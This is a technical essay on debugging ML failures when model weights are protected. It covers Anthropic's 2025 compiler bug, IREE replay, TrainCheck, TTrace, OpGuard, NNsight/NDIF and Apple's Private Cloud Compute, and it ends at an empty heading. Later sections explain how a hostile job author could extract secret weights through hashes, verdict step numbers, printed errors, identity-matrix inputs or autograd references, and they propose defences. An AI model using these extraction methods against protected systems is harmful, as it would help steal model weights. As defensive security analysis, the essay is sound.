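The XLA bug that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 depended both on values and on what the compiler did with them. Engineers often couldn't look at the inputs that had triggered the fault because access rules protected users' conversations. Debugging with protected weights poses a similar difficulty.

The bug affected how Anthropic's Claude models choose the next token. A model computes a probability for every possible token, keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one of them at random. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

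The cause was a mismatch in precision. The models computed probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes didn't. In a simple version of this problem, the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4009. One step computes the maximum in 32 bits as 0.4009. The next step keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that large, but both probabilities round to 0.40039 in bf16, so it discards both tokens.

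In August 2025 the engineers reproduced the mismatch in a minimal program and found that XLA's settings allowed it. Late that month they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a real compiler bug. The code used approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a machine processes together), the compiled version returned completely wrong results.

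Users noticed worse answers, but the fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The outcome depended on which operations ran before and after top-k, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The JAX documentation warns of this kind of effect when a print statement breaks up fused code. Because the fault also depended on batch size, a user's prompt alone might not be enough to reproduce it.

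Anthropic reports other reasons for the slow diagnosis besides the two unrelated bugs. Its tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. Privacy controls also kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback. The company doesn't estimate how much each of these delayed the diagnosis.

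A small standalone program finally isolated the top-k fault. Anthropic sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm, and noted that the same code returned correct results on CPUs. Anthropic also published the program, so it almost certainly contained no secret weights or private conversations. Someone who knew which operation to suspect could demonstrate the bug without protected data, but identifying that operation was the hard part.

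The case also shows how a replay can mislead. A researcher who ran the failed graph on her own CPU would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the compiler was not at fault. Extracting top-k into a separate graph could also have hidden the bug, because top-k's behaviour depended on the neighbouring operations. A more promising test would run top-k with its surrounding code on a TPU, using many batch sizes and random lists of probabilities. The largest number in any list is easy to find by other means, so each result can be checked without knowing what a real model would produce.

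The same property allows a check inside the protected environment. The graph can compare the largest value that top-k returns with the list's true maximum and return a single bit. Like the summary taps, the comparison would work best as a permanent part of the program. In InfoQ's report, the software developer Mike Hearn criticised the published test for the compiler bug for only printing its outputs instead of checking them automatically.

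Anthropic's engineers began reversing the change before they fully understood the bug. They reversed it for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after matching users' complaints to the bug. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, which Anthropic says was a precaution. They then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved some other operations to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

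### Replaying next to the weights

When a failure does need the real weights, the operator can replay it inside the protected environment. A snapshot would work, but each one could be another complete copy of the model to guard. IREE, an open-source compiler and runtime for machine learning, can avoid the copy by recording parameters by reference. IREE's *Device replay* describes a recording that contains the work a program sent to the chip, including the machine code, the operations and the order in which they depend on one another. Four settings control what happens to the files the program reads:

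| Setting | What goes into the recording |
|---|---|
| Reference (the default) | The file's location and some details to identify it |
| Capture ranges | The parts of the file that the program read |
| Capture all | The whole file |
| Fail | Nothing, because recording stops with an error if the program uses an external file |

By default, a replay opens the original weight file, checks that it is the right one, and repeats the recorded work. The check normally compares details such as the file's length and modification time. The operator can instead require a digest, a short code computed from every byte of the file, but computing it can take a very long time for a large model.

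An operator could record a failing job this way and give the researcher only the outcome of each replay, withholding the inputs, activations and weights. She could suggest a change to the graph, and the operator would test it on the same inputs that had failed and tell her whether it worked. For an intermittent fault, the operator could replay the recording many times and report the number of failures.

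IREE's developers designed the reference setting to avoid copying parameter files of 40 GB or 1 TB, not to keep them secret. Even under this setting, the recording includes data that the host writes to the chip by other routes, so the weights can end up in it if the operator's software first loads them into ordinary memory and copies them from there. The recording should therefore stay inside the environment.

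The researcher also can't replay the recording elsewhere with a synthetic weight file. IREE lets her point the replay to a new location, but the file there must match the recorded details. A synthetic file of the same length would normally fail because its modification time differs, and it would certainly fail a digest check. For bug reports, IREE suggests making a separate recording with a small test file and capturing the parts the program reads.

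IREE can also replace a piece of recorded machine code with a new version while keeping everything else the same, including the inputs, which is a quick way to test a repair. This is dangerous here because a researcher who could supply machine code would bypass the rule that she may submit only graphs. IREE checks that the replacement has the right interface, but this check doesn't show what the code does. The operator should instead accept a revised graph and compile it inside the environment.

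IREE's replay can't yet handle the largest models because it doesn't support collectives, the operations in which several chips exchange and combine data. It stops with an error when a recording contains them. A model with 348 GB of weights doesn't fit on one chip and normally needs collectives in every layer. XLA has a separate replay tool that handles communication between machines, but OpenXLA's guide to it doesn't describe a way to record weights by reference, so an operator would have to build that part.

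## TrainCheck and TTrace: finding silent training errors from recorded values

An operator can replay a failed job next to the weights only after someone notices that it failed. Some errors, which engineers call silent errors, cause no crash or NaN, and the loss keeps falling. Two systems from 2025, TrainCheck and TTrace, look for these errors by recording values during training and checking the records automatically. Their developers had full access to the machines and weren't protecting any weights. But an automatic check works without anyone seeing the values, so an operator could run one inside the protected environment and tell the researcher only whether the check failed and, if so, in which layer and at which training step.

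### Copies that drifted apart

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues designed TrainCheck after studying 88 silent errors with known causes (*Training with Confidence*, 2025). User code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers.

The TrainCheck paper's main example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The training software split the large weight matrices across the GPUs. The normalisation layers are small, so several GPUs kept whole copies, which should have stayed identical. Because of a bug, the optimizer (the code that updates the weights) clipped, or scaled down, large gradients for these layers on only one GPU. The copies drifted apart while the loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for 10 days.

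### Learning rules from healthy runs

TrainCheck could have caught this error with a simple rule: copies of the same weights must match. Nobody has to write such rules by hand, because TrainCheck infers them in four steps:

1. It runs programs that are known to work, such as official tutorials, and records their function calls and the state of the model and optimizer. Instead of each tensor's values, it stores a hash, a short code computed from them.
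2. It generates candidate rules from five templates. One template requires two tensors to be equal, for example, and another requires certain functions to run in a fixed order.
3. For each candidate, it collects the cases where the rule held and the cases where it didn't, and searches for a condition that separates them.
4. If it finds no such condition, it discards the candidate.

The third step matters most for BLOOM. In the healthy runs, the candidate rule "weights are equal on every GPU" failed 38 times for each time it held, because most weights are split between GPUs. A filter that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for weights labelled as unsplit, and kept it with that condition.

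TrainCheck learned this rule from a run on two GPUs, and none of the rules in the study needed more than four GPUs or 100 training steps. A researcher could therefore have TrainCheck learn rules from a proxy model outside the environment. During the real job, TrainCheck records only what the chosen rules need and checks them as training proceeds.

### What TrainCheck caught

TrainCheck's developers reproduced 20 real errors, ranging from forgotten function calls to a faulty driver that lost data travelling between GPUs. TrainCheck caught 18, each at most one training step after the fault first took effect. Three methods that monitor the loss and similar measures together caught two. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early and another confined to the function that saves the model. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. These tests ran on servers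 with at most eight GPUs, so they don't show how well TrainCheck works at BLOOM's scale.

The broken rule identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and pointed close to it in the other eight. For BLOOM, only the unsplit weights broke the rule, which pointed directly to the optimizer's handling of the normalisation layers.

On healthy programs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. An engineer may still have to sort through many alarms. TrainCheck reported 100 violations for one of the new bugs when using rules from a single tutorial, 48 of them irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant ones concerned a function the failing model never used, and the developers could dismiss them quickly because they could read the rules. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, although one toy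 program took 1.6 times as long.

TrainCheck can't be used unchanged on compiled graphs, because it attaches to Python functions, interferes with PyTorch's compiler and can't analyse the optimised code. The researcher could check rules about function calls on her own machine before submitting the graph, because these rules don't depend on the weights. Rules about values would have to become ordinary operations in the graph, like the checks that checkify adds. For the BLOOM rule, each GPU would compare its copy with the first GPU's and return a flag.

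### Comparing many GPUs with one

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors without learned rules, by comparing training on many GPUs with training the same model on one, where fewer things can go wrong. Both versions start from the same parameters and process the same data for one step. TTrace records the inputs and outputs of each module (a layer or part of one), along with the gradients and the updated weights. It then joins the pieces of each tensor from the different GPUs and compares the complete tensor with its counterpart from the single GPU.

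Even two correct runs don't match exactly, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. TTrace measures the difference between a reference tensor A and its counterpart B as

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the norm. A single fixed limit on this number would not work, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. TTrace therefore runs the reference a second time with slightly altered inputs. The alteration is about the size of one rounding error, which in bf16 is less than 1% of the value. The amount by which each tensor changes between the two reference runs shows how much rounding error to expect there, and TTrace sets that tensor's tolerance accordingly.

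The paper also gives a mathematical argument for this method. If no layer greatly amplifies small changes in its input, the expected error in the activations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The paper proves that newly initialised transformer layers are likely to meet this condition. In tests, the accumulated rounding error stayed close to the size of a single rounding error, while the two bugs plotted in the paper caused errors about 100 times as large.

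A fault in the first module can make every later tensor wrong. To find the source, TTrace runs the comparison again but gives each module a made-up input that is identical in both versions. Errors can no longer spread from one module to the next, so only the faulty module's output still differs.

TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that its developers reproduced from NVIDIA's training software and three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Eight of the 14 were wrong computations, four were wrong communication between GPUs and two were missing communication. One known bug selected the wrong entries from the table that turns tokens into vectors. With that bug, the loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%, but TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

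TTrace starts from newly initialised parameters, so a researcher with the same training software could look for such bugs on her own machines with synthetic weights. TrainVerify, a system by Lu, Miao and colleagues, can find some of these bugs without recorded values. It proves mathematically that a plan for dividing a model among GPUs computes the same thing as the original model. A proof about the plan can't reveal a faulty chip or a mistake in the code that carries out the plan.

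The single-GPU reference limits TTrace to small models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's engineers avoid this problem by testing only part of a model. Their check takes the first few layers of a released model, enough to include every type of layer, and runs one training step with the real weights. It compares the gradients with those from a 32-bit run on a CPU, and fails any group of weights, such as those for attention, whose gradients differ by more than four times the measured noise. If the check can't complete a comparison, it reports that instead of a pass, which would be especially important for a researcher who sees only the verdict. Along with checks on data, saved files and other parts of training, it helped find 61 problems in September and October 2026, 32 of them silent.

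### Errors smaller than the tolerance

In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested TTrace on 20 failures from production training at ByteDance. Only four of the jobs could run on a single GPU, so the researchers supplied a different reference for the others. TTrace detected 11 of the 20 failures and on average narrowed the search to about seven modules. It missed intermittent faults and errors small enough to fall within its tolerance. TTrace competes with the researchers' own system, OpGuard, and was tested on jobs it wasn't designed for, but the failures were real.

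OpGuard finds the first operation where two runs differ, with no tolerance. Engineers first fix the random choices and the order of additions, so that two correct runs should match to the last bit. OpGuard compares 32-bit fingerprints instead of full tensors, and it works with PyTorch's compiler. In all 20 cases, it led engineers to the faulty operation or the first one to use its output. For 11 cases with good records, diagnosis by hand had taken between four hours and 14 days, and the engineers estimated 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard.

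In one of these failures, a timing fault corrupted a few rows of a gradient around step 3,080, and only for rare token patterns. A replay on synthetic data would probably never trigger it, so detecting this kind of fault requires checks during the real run.

Checks can hide a fault, as the JAX documentation warns for prints. When Zhou and colleagues used a tracer that made the GPUs wait for one another, they could no longer reproduce four of the 20 bugs. With a plain sum in place of the fingerprint, the search was less precise and found the exact operation in only 14 cases. The norms and maxima in a tap log would probably miss some of these errors too.

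Full tensor dumps would be too slow here even if the weights weren't secret. Zhou and colleagues report that running with them takes about 3,000 times as long as normal, compared with 1.25 to 1.95 times for OpGuard's two debugging modes.

### What has to leave the environment

For the model with 174 billion weights and 768 taps, all three systems could keep their recordings inside:

| System | What stays inside | What the researcher receives |
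|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | Hashes of weights and gradients | Number of the broken rule, layer and step |
| TTrace | About 1 TB of tensors per step | Verdict, tap and step |
| OpGuard | A 4-byte fingerprint per tap, about 3 KB per step | First differing tap and step |

TTrace would record 155 GB of activations, 155 GB of activation gradients, 348 GB of weight gradients and 348 GB of updated weights, all in 2-byte numbers. Making the comparison outside would therefore mean exporting the whole model. The verdict fits into 4 bytes, since it needs 1 bit for pass or fail, 10 bits for the tap and 17 bits for a step number up to 100,000. TrainCheck's report also fits into 4 bytes if there are no more than 100 rules. As with checkify's error codes, the researcher can look up the text on her own machine, which would also help her dismiss irrelevant alarms.

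The first location isn't always enough. In one ByteDance failure, a hardware error flipped one bit and sent a token to the wrong expert. The job failed about 30 operations later because two arrays had different shapes, and engineers connected the error to the failure by following the differences from one operation to the next. A flag for every tap, 96 bytes in all, would let a researcher do something similar without seeing any values.

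### When the author of the job is a thief

Neither the TrainCheck study nor the TTrace study tested its system under an output cap or against a hostile author. Both assume that whoever runs the check wants to find the bug.

Hashes and fingerprints of very small tensors can reveal the weights. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone who obtains the hash of a single weight can hash every value and find the match. OpGuard's fingerprints are even easier to exploit. They combine a tensor's 4-byte blocks bit by bit, so the fingerprint of a tensor that holds only two 16-bit weights is the two weights themselves. The operator should therefore compare hashes and fingerprints inside the protected environment and release neither.

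Verdicts can also leak weights if the thief can choose the reference. Suppose a job compares one protected weight with a number that starts at the lowest possible value and moves up to the next possible value at each training step. If the check fails as soon as the number reaches the weight, the step number in the verdict reveals the weight exactly. The operator can prevent this by choosing the rules, references and tolerances.

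Even then, the thief writes the graph and can hide a secret in a correct verdict, just as they could in the location of a NaN. They only need to make two copies of a tensor differ at a step whose number is the secret. The operator therefore also has to limit how many verdicts it releases. At one 4-byte verdict per job, copying all 348 GB of weights would take 87 billion jobs.

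## NNsight: running research graphs on a remotely held model

Few universities own enough hardware to run very large models, so academic researchers who study these models usually have no direct access to the machines that run them. Some use NNsight, a Python library for reading and changing a model's activations while it runs, together with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs NNsight experiments on models it hosts. A researcher submits an experiment, and the server runs it inside the model and returns only the tensors she has marked with `save()`.

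This is the closest working system to a protected environment that accepts graphs and returns tensors, but its developers didn't build it to keep weights secret. According to NDIF's *Get Started* page, the service hosts open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. It is meant to spare researchers the work of running them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much better open models existed.

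### An experiment as a graph

In the 2024 design, an experiment is an intervention graph, a set of tensor operations that plugs into the model's own graph at chosen points. The paper's example uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher takes the numbers that enter one of layer 16's weight matrices and sets three of them to 10. The model then completes the sentence with "lie". In simplified notation, the intervention graph is:

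```
a = get(input of the matrix in layer 16)
b = a, with entries 394, 5490 and 8929 set to 10
set(input of the matrix in layer 16, b)
out = get(output of the model)
save(out)
```

A getter copies a value from the model into the experiment, much like a tap, and a setter puts a value from the experiment back into the model. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use layer 20's output to change layer 10 in the same pass.

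Setters are useful for testing explanations of a bug. If she suspects that one huge activation causes a NaN, she can replace it with a normal value and see whether the NaN disappears.

### One request from code to result

Llama 3.1 8B and its larger sibling, 70B, have widths of 4,096 and 8,192, the same as the two models in the example of the truth direction. With NNsight, the researcher would write that job roughly like this:

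```
with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    h = output of layer 20, last token            (500 × 8192)
    u = h / sqrt(sum of squares of each row)
    d = mean(u[truthful]) − mean(u[false])
    direction = save(d / length of d)             (8192)
```

NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide* and a January 2026 update by Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) describe how the request travels:

1. NNsight captures the code inside the block without running it, compresses it together with the prompts, and sends the package to NDIF.
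2. NDIF checks her access key and puts the request in the queue for the model she chose. It keeps one copy of each model loaded and shares it among all users.
3. The model processes the prompts. When it reaches layer 20, the server passes that layer's output to her code, which has been waiting for it.
4. The server discards every value she didn't save.
5. Her computer downloads the saved values and loads them as ordinary tensors.

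The result is 16 kilobytes, while the 500 activation vectors, which total 8.2 megabytes, stay on the server. NDIF works this way for speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with Petals, a service that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back. The two performed similarly on ordinary requests, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because it made the changes and computed the final measure on the server.

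### Finding mistakes before the job leaves

The simplest debugging method is to remove `remote=True` and run the same code on a small model. Locally, she can print any value or open an interactive debugger inside the block. This finds most ordinary mistakes, but it wouldn't find her overflow, because the job works at a width of 4,096.

She can also test the code against the large model without its weights. When she names a remote model, NNsight builds a version of it on her computer that has every layer but no weight values. The `scan()` command then runs her code on FakeTensors, PyTorch's placeholders that have a shape and a number format but no data. If she had typed 4,096 into her code as a fixed width, the scan would fail on her laptop within seconds, before she joined a queue. The guide's example is an edit to position 10 of a tensor, which fails if the tensor has fewer than 11 positions.

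FakeTensors hold no values, so they can't reveal an overflow or evaluate a condition such as "if any activation exceeds 100". A scan therefore can't show her which branch the real job will take. For a secret model, the operator would also have to give her the empty version, which discloses the architecture.

### Follow-up questions in a single request

With the JAX taps, each new question meant another submission. NNsight's sessions avoid some of these submissions by bundling several runs of the model into one request. Later runs can use values from earlier ones, and those values stay on the server unless she saves them.

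The guide shows this with three runs. The first processes "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and keeps the last token's activation from the output of one layer. The second processes the same sentence about Shaquille O'Neal and records the predicted word. The third repeats the O'Neal sentence with Rapinoe's activation in place of the original, to see whether the prediction changes. The user receives only the two predictions.

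A session could have diagnosed the overflow. The researcher would write two runs. The first would check whether any sum of squares is infinite. If one is, the second would repeat the sums in a 32-bit format and save the largest. She would get back 73,728, a 4-byte value above the 16-bit limit. But she has to decide what to check before she submits the job, and an unexpected result still means another request.

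### What comes back when a remote job fails

NNsight rebuilds error messages to show the line the user wrote, while keeping the original error type. This is necessary because NNsight extracts the user's code, recompiles it and runs it in a separate thread, so an unprocessed error would point to the library's own files. Some messages also show where in the model the problem arose. If the code requests layer 5's output and then layer 2's, NNsight reports that it missed the value from layer 2, because the model had already passed that point.

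Print statements work on the server too. NDIF captures the printed text and sends it to her as a log message. The guide's example prints the shape and mean of a layer's output. One line that printed the largest sum of squares would have shown "inf" and ended the search, whereas an ordinary print statement in JAX would have shown only a placeholder.

Some failures occur because the user's computer and the server run different software. Fiotto-Kaufman added a command called `compare()`, which fetches the server's Python version and package list and highlights how they differ from the user's. An operator could offer this at little risk to the weights, although an attacker could use the exact versions to work out which known flaws to try.

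NDIF added streaming to NNsight in February 2025. Streaming is a host callback in which the host is the researcher's own computer. The server pauses the experiment mid-job, sends values and part of the experiment to her machine to run there, and continues with the values she sends back.

These tools don't remove all the manual work. *eDIF* (2025), a feasibility study of a European cluster compatible with NDIF, lists automated error handling among its proposed upgrades, so the cluster's staff probably still handled some failures by hand.

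All of this is helpful with open weights, but if the weights were protected, a thief could extract them through `save()`, printed text, error messages or streamed values. They could print a matrix instead of saving it, or put the numbers into the message of an error they raise on purpose. At four characters per weight, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix makes 268 megabytes of text, twice its size as a 16-bit tensor. NNsight has a setting that turns remote logging off, but the user controls it, so it wouldn't stop a thief. The operator would have to close each route on the server or count its bytes towards the output cap.

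### From a graph to a Python program

The prints and conditions in these examples are possible because NNsight no longer works quite as the 2024 paper describes. What a user sends has changed considerably:

| Version | What the researcher writes | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | PyTorch operations on placeholders | A graph of operations |
| 0.5 (prerelease June 2025) | Any Python code | Python functions as bytecode |
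| 0.5.16 (January 2026) | Any Python code | Python functions as source text |

Python translates a program into a compact form called bytecode before running it. Bytecode differs between Python versions, so a user with version 3.10 could have trouble with a server on 3.11. Fiotto-Kaufman switched from bytecode to source text to solve this. The same update lets users send their own helper files with a request, so the server doesn't fail because those files are missing. The page for version 0.8.4 of NDIF's *nnsight*, released in November 2026, still includes the invitation to "write ordinary Python".

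This is a clear improvement for researchers, but an operator with secret weights loses the main advantage of accepting graphs. In the 2024 design, NDIF could check every operation in a graph against a list of permitted ones and reject the rest, but that doesn't work on an ordinary Python program.

NDIF's documentation for remote runs has a section on a whitelist of Python modules. Such a list limits which libraries a program can load, but it doesn't stop the program from following references between Python objects. For example, when gradient tracking is on, a layer's output carries a record of the values PyTorch needs to compute gradients, and that record can include the weight matrix. A program can follow these references to the matrix without loading any library or naming a parameter. To protect the weights, the operator would have to find and block every such path.

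Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted their graphs with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers run any code on a remote model. They pointed out that running arbitrary code makes it unsafe for users to share a model, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. Separate copies protect users from one another, but they don't protect the weights from the user.

An operator could keep NNsight's programming style and still have a narrow interface by requiring the researcher's computer to trace the code into a graph before sending it. The researcher would then lose ordinary print statements and any conditions that the graph can't express as tensor operations. Most of her debugging would again depend on taps and error flags.

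### Computing a matrix without naming it

Suppose the operator does require graphs and also adopts the simplest rule for a secret model, which is never to return a parameter tensor. The server can identify the weight tensors and rejects any graph that reads one directly.

NDIF's 2024 design had a similar ban, for a different reason. If one user changed the shared weights, everyone else's results would change too. According to the paper, users can still simulate a change to the weights. If a layer computes y = xW, where x is its input and W its weight matrix, a researcher who wants to test the matrix W + D can add xD to the layer's output without changing W, because xW + xD = x(W + D).

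The same arithmetic lets a thief read W. Take a layer with this 2-by-2 matrix:

```
W =  3  −1
     2   5
```

For the input (1, 0), the output is 1 × (3, −1) + 0 × (2, 5) = (3, −1), the first row of W. For the input (0, 1), it is (2, 5), the second row. If the thief submits both inputs together, they form the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

```
1  0     3  −1      3  −1
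0  1  ×  2   5   =  2   5
```

The output is W, even though the graph never read a parameter and the tensor it returned was produced as an activation. The copy is exact because multiplying by one and adding zeros causes no rounding error. If the layer adds a constant to each output, the thief can first feed in zeros to learn the constants and then subtract them.

NNsight makes this easy because researchers often need to apply a layer to a value it wouldn't normally receive. In a technique called the logit lens, they pass activations from the middle of the model through its last layer to see which word the model would predict at that point. The same line of code with an identity matrix in place of the activations returns the last layer's weights.

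Setters can also leak weights. In the "lie" example, the researcher set three inputs of a matrix to 10. A thief could instead set one input to 1 and all the others to 0, and read off a row of the matrix. The matrix has 14,336 inputs, and each token in a prompt can be used to read a different row, so 144 prompts of 100 tokens would be enough to copy it.

Rejecting the identity matrix wouldn't help, because almost any other square matrix works too. With the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same layer gives:

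```
1   1     3  −1      5   4
1  −1  ×  2   5   =  1  −6
```

The thief then recovers the two rows of W on their own computer. Half the sum of the two output rows is (3, −1), and half their difference is (2, 5). Neither row of W appears in the returned output, so a filter that compares outputs with the weights would find no match.

A stricter operator who blocked every tensor that depends on W would also block every activation after that layer and the model's final answer. The researcher's truth direction depends on nearly all the weights in the first 20 layers. The numbers continue to carry information about the weights throughout the computation.

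Forbidding chosen inputs is more promising, because without setters or direct calls to a layer, nobody can feed in an identity matrix. But researchers would lose the logit lens, the swapped activations in the session example and the setter test for a suspect value. A thief could also still try to solve for W from the activations that ordinary text produces, if the operator releases enough of them.

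However, the identity trick doesn't make the matrix any smaller. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, suggests using the size of the weights to protect closed models on services like NDIF. The provider would limit download bandwidth so tightly that stealing a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years. The proposal assumes that researchers can do all their legitimate work with small downloads. The truth-direction job fits that assumption, since a 348-gigabyte model is 21 million times as large as the job's result. But a researcher who needs a full activation dump to find a fault would soon reach the limit.

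## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: servers that emit only pre-approved logs

Apple restricts what data leaving its servers may contain, whereas Bau's proposal limits only how many bytes researchers can download. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. They have to decrypt each request to answer it, but Apple promises that nobody except the user can read it, not even Apple's staff. Apple designed PCC to protect users' data, not to protect weights from researchers. But its engineers have to keep a large AI service running without looking inside the machines, much like a researcher whose job has failed on protected weights.

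### Why the servers have no debugger

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post announcing the design, describes troubleshooting as one way ordinary cloud services leak data. During troubleshooting, a machine that distributes requests may log thousands of them in full. An administrator rescuing data from a failing server may also copy private data. Criminals steal administrators' passwords to get the same access.

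Apple therefore gave PCC servers, called nodes, no remote shell (a command line for controlling a machine from elsewhere), no interactive debugger and no way to turn on developer mode. Staff can't install these tools during an outage, because a node runs only code that Apple has signed in advance, and nobody can change that code while the node is running.

The same rule would stop the researcher's job, because XLA turns each submitted graph into new machine code and PCC nodes block the creation of new code at runtime. An operator who copied Apple's rule would have to compile and sign every graph on separate machines first. *PCC*, a June 2024 review by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that JAX relies heavily on this kind of compilation, which has long been a source of security flaws. Apple avoided it by writing its own machine-learning software in Swift, which is compiled in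 advance.

A crash leaves little evidence on a PCC node. The node encrypts its data volume with random keys that it never saves and replaces at every reboot, so if a crash forces a restart, any crash file on that volume becomes unreadable.

### What may leave a node

PCC has no general-purpose logging. According to Apple, only logs and metrics that are "pre-specified, structured, and audited" can leave a node. Apple decides before a release what the node may report and gives each report a fixed form, and several independent layers of review check for private data. A program on the node, splunkloggingd, filters outgoing logs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the filter among the components whose source code Apple has published.

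A made-up example shows how a filter of this kind works. Suppose the list of permitted events, or allowlist, has one entry:

```
event:   nonfinite_value
fields:  operation  (whole number from 0 to 1023)
         release    (number of a published version)
```

The software on the node then tries to log three things:

```
1.  nonfinite_value  operation=417  release=12
2.  nonfinite_value  operation=417  release=12  prompt="My test results..."
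3.  "Retrying the request about my test results..."
```

The first record matches the list and leaves the node. The second has an extra field, so the filter removes the field or drops the whole record. The filter drops the third because free text isn't on the list, so nothing leaks if a programmer forgets to delete a debugging line. An operator could instead record everything and remove secrets afterwards, but any secret the removal software doesn't recognise would get out.

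An allowlist can also leave out information that engineers need. Trail of Bits suspected that most of Apple's metrics would help staff keep the servers running but wouldn't show whether the model was still performing well. Its example was drift, in which users' requests gradually stop resembling the training data and the answers get worse. It wrote this before Apple released any code, and said a full analysis would depend on Apple publishing the log fields.

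A log of crashes, memory use and response times could also have looked normal while a compiler bug degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. A one-bit field recording the result of the top-k check would have exposed the bug, but only if someone had already added that field to the approved list.

Apple's staff also have some other tools. The news site 9to5Mac lists CloudMetrics and CloudRemoteDiagnostics among the published source projects. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the contents page of Apple's security guide in July 2026. The page lists a chapter on "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities" and another on settings that staff can change while a node is running. An operator guarding weights could use such settings to switch on an approved set of taps after a failure without releasing new software.

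### Debugging a copy of the server

Engineers can't attach a debugger to a production node, but they can debug a copy of its software in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, a virtual machine that runs on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple adapted the kernel and boot process for the virtual machine, but the programs that run on top of them work as they do on a real node. Outside researchers can start any listed release, send it requests, modify it and debug it. Apple's own engineers can presumably use the same environment to reproduce faults.

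The copy runs demonstration models on the researcher's own requests, so it is good at reproducing faults in the software around the model, such as a parser that fails on a long request. It may not reproduce faults that depend on real weights, real requests or many connected machines, for the same reasons that a replay on synthetic weights can miss them. A Mac with 16 GB of memory also couldn't hold a 348 GB model.

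Apple connects the copy to the production servers through attestation, in which a machine signs a report of what it is running. When a node starts, its hardware computes a short code, called a measurement, from the software and signs a report containing it. Apple lists the measurement of every release in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and publishes the software within 90 days. A user's device checks the node's report against the log and encrypts its request so that only a node running a listed release can read it. Outsiders can therefore inspect the same program that handles real requests.

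But they can't easily match that program to readable source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple has published only part of the source and that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the released programs from it. The programs also lack symbols, the names that link machine code to the source. Without them, an engineer who knows where a program crashed still has to work out which function was running.

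Dittmar and colleagues found one difference between PCC's published code and the live service by altering request tokens. Each request carries a token showing that the device may use PCC, and the token has five fields. The researchers filled one field at a time with zeros and noted whether the server answered. It rejected tokens with a zeroed challenge or key number but accepted those with a zeroed type, random number or signature, even when all three were zeroed at once. So the server wasn't checking the signature, although the published code contains that check. An attacker would still have needed a second valid token to use the service.

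Someone debugging a job on protected weights could use this method too. The researcher whose sum of squares overflowed could resubmit her graph several times, switching a different step from 16 to 32 bits each time. The NaNs would disappear only when she changed the sum. She wouldn't need logs, but each test would require another run.

The method works best when the researcher controls the change. When Dittmar and colleagues sent an expired token of another kind, the Mac reported only that the service was unavailable. They knew the cause because they had sent the token themselves, but an ordinary user could not have identified it from that message.

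### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the core requirements as "exactly the same", including the ban on privileged access, which includes the logging limits. The announcement doesn't mention logs separately, so the old rules appear to apply, but it doesn't list the permitted log fields for the new machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

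A virtual machine on a Mac can't reproduce faults in the extension's NVIDIA GPUs or Intel security hardware, so Apple promised researchers access to live nodes in a research mode through its bug bounty programme. The new design also keeps the node's attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a memory dump from a crashed inference program shouldn't contain those keys.

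### Debug mode and the key server

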